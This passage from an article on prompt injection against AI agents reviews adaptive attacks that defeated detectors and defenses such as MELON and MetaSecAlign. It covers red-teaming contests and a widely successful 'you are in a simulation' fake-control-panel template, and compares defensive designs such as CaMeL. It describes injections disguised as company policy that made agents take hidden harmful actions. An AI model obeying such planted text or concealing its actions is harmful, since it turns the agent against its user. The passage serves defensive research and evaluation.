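The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. A developer who used that attack to compare defenses on GPT-5 Mini would have given a perfect score to every defense and to the undefended model.

PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard and the Protect AI detector are classifiers for detecting injections. Many of the texts that got past them presented the harmful action as company policy or as a routine step in the user's task, with no obvious command to disregard the user. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector could not flag such texts without also flagging many harmless ones. The stricter detectors already interfered with ordinary use. Gemini completed about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it.

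MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The wording of the injection doesn't matter, but the defense relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run. Once the search accounted for how MELON works, it produced injections that took effect only in the real run.

Training on known attacks did not help much either. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The adaptive search raised it to 96%.

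Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios where they could compare people with the search program, at least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. The best individual succeeded in 75%, and the two others who attempted all 29 did worse than the program. A large group of people is therefore very good at finding some attack, but it doesn't necessarily find every kind. Shorter texts also earned more points, which discouraged both long stories and long strings of gibberish.

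Participants could watch the agent's actions as it worked and didn't have to hide the result from the user. But they scored only if the agent also finished the user's task, which would make the attack less noticeable in practice.

### Competitions that require a normal-looking reply

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that tested 22 models with both injections and attacks typed directly into the chat. Dziemian and colleagues say it did not require concealment either. In their own competition, the agent's final reply usually had to show no sign of the attack.

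That requirement greatly lowers the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, so its published rate is 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of the attempts with a harmful action passed the check, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of all attempts, four times its published rate of 0.5%. The published rates suit a developer worried about fraud that users never discover. If the danger is a deleted database, the rates of harmful action matter more, because learning about the deletion afterwards doesn't restore the data.

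The planted text was sometimes bizarre. The most widely successful template told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. Nearly identical versions worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Nasr and colleagues' contest included detectors that read the text, so participants had more reason to make it plausible.

A single participant contributed all 63 versions of the simulation attack. The organizers removed exact duplicates, but not near-copies like these. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Zorz also reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. The number of attacks in a test suite is therefore a poor measure of its coverage.

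Test results also depend on which model the attacks came from, and attacks collected on a weak model can make a strong one look safe. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those collected from Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus.

The rerun included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded against it 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests progress, but no participant had tuned an attack against the newer model, and the same kind of fixed test had made Gemini 2.5 look safer than it was.

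New attacks and models are one reason to repeat such competitions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026, as well as a three-week public contest that pays for injections that work on agents in commercial use.

### Whether an injection looks like an attack

OpenAI now describes prompt injection as social engineering rather than mainly as suspicious strings. *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as a type of social engineering and compares it with phishing. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) states that the most effective real attacks "increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple prompt overrides". In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

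The comparison fits because the injections that got past the detectors resembled ordinary office notes, just as a fraudulent invoice works by resembling a real one.

The Decoder calls the comparison misleading, and in some respects it is. Employees differ, and one who recognizes a scam can warn the rest. An attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, and the simulation attack worked on models from several companies. On the other hand, a developer can restrict exactly what an agent can do, which is much harder with an employee.

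eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes attacker models that learn by trial and error to write injections for OpenAI's browser agent. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks they find and uses records of them to improve its monitoring. These attacks can unfold over many steps, whereas Google's published tests involved a single extra function call. But the training can only cover attacks that the attacker models discover.

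### Limiting what the text can cause

Another approach is to assume that some injections will fool the model and to limit the damage they can do. For example, OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts where possible and to give it specific tasks instead of broad permission to act on emails, according to The Decoder. If an agent isn't logged in to the user's bank, even a persuasive web page can't make it transfer money from there.

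CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds such limits into the agent and treats the model as a component that might be compromised. Nasr and colleagues group it with "plan-then-execute" designs, in which the system chooses its steps before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the plan is to fetch the email and summarize it. An instruction in the email to send out a passport number has no effect, whether it is gibberish, polite English or invisible, because the plan contains no step for sending anything.

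Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they chose. They add that the designs work only for a limited set of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. For example, an agent cannot plan all its steps in advance if a user asks it to do whatever the latest email from a manager requires. The manager's email has to influence the agent's actions, so a forged email could influence them too.

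A fixed plan also doesn't make the information in a document true. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the plan includes reading the account number and sending money to it. If that number is false, the agent would pay the wrong account unless the system also restricts which accounts it may pay. The agent could also repeat a false claim in a summary without taking any forbidden action.

Shi and colleagues see designs like CaMeL as an addition to training, not a replacement. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these designs on tasks in which the agent's steps partly depend on what it reads. The guarantee is weakest on such tasks, which include many of the jobs people want to give an agent.
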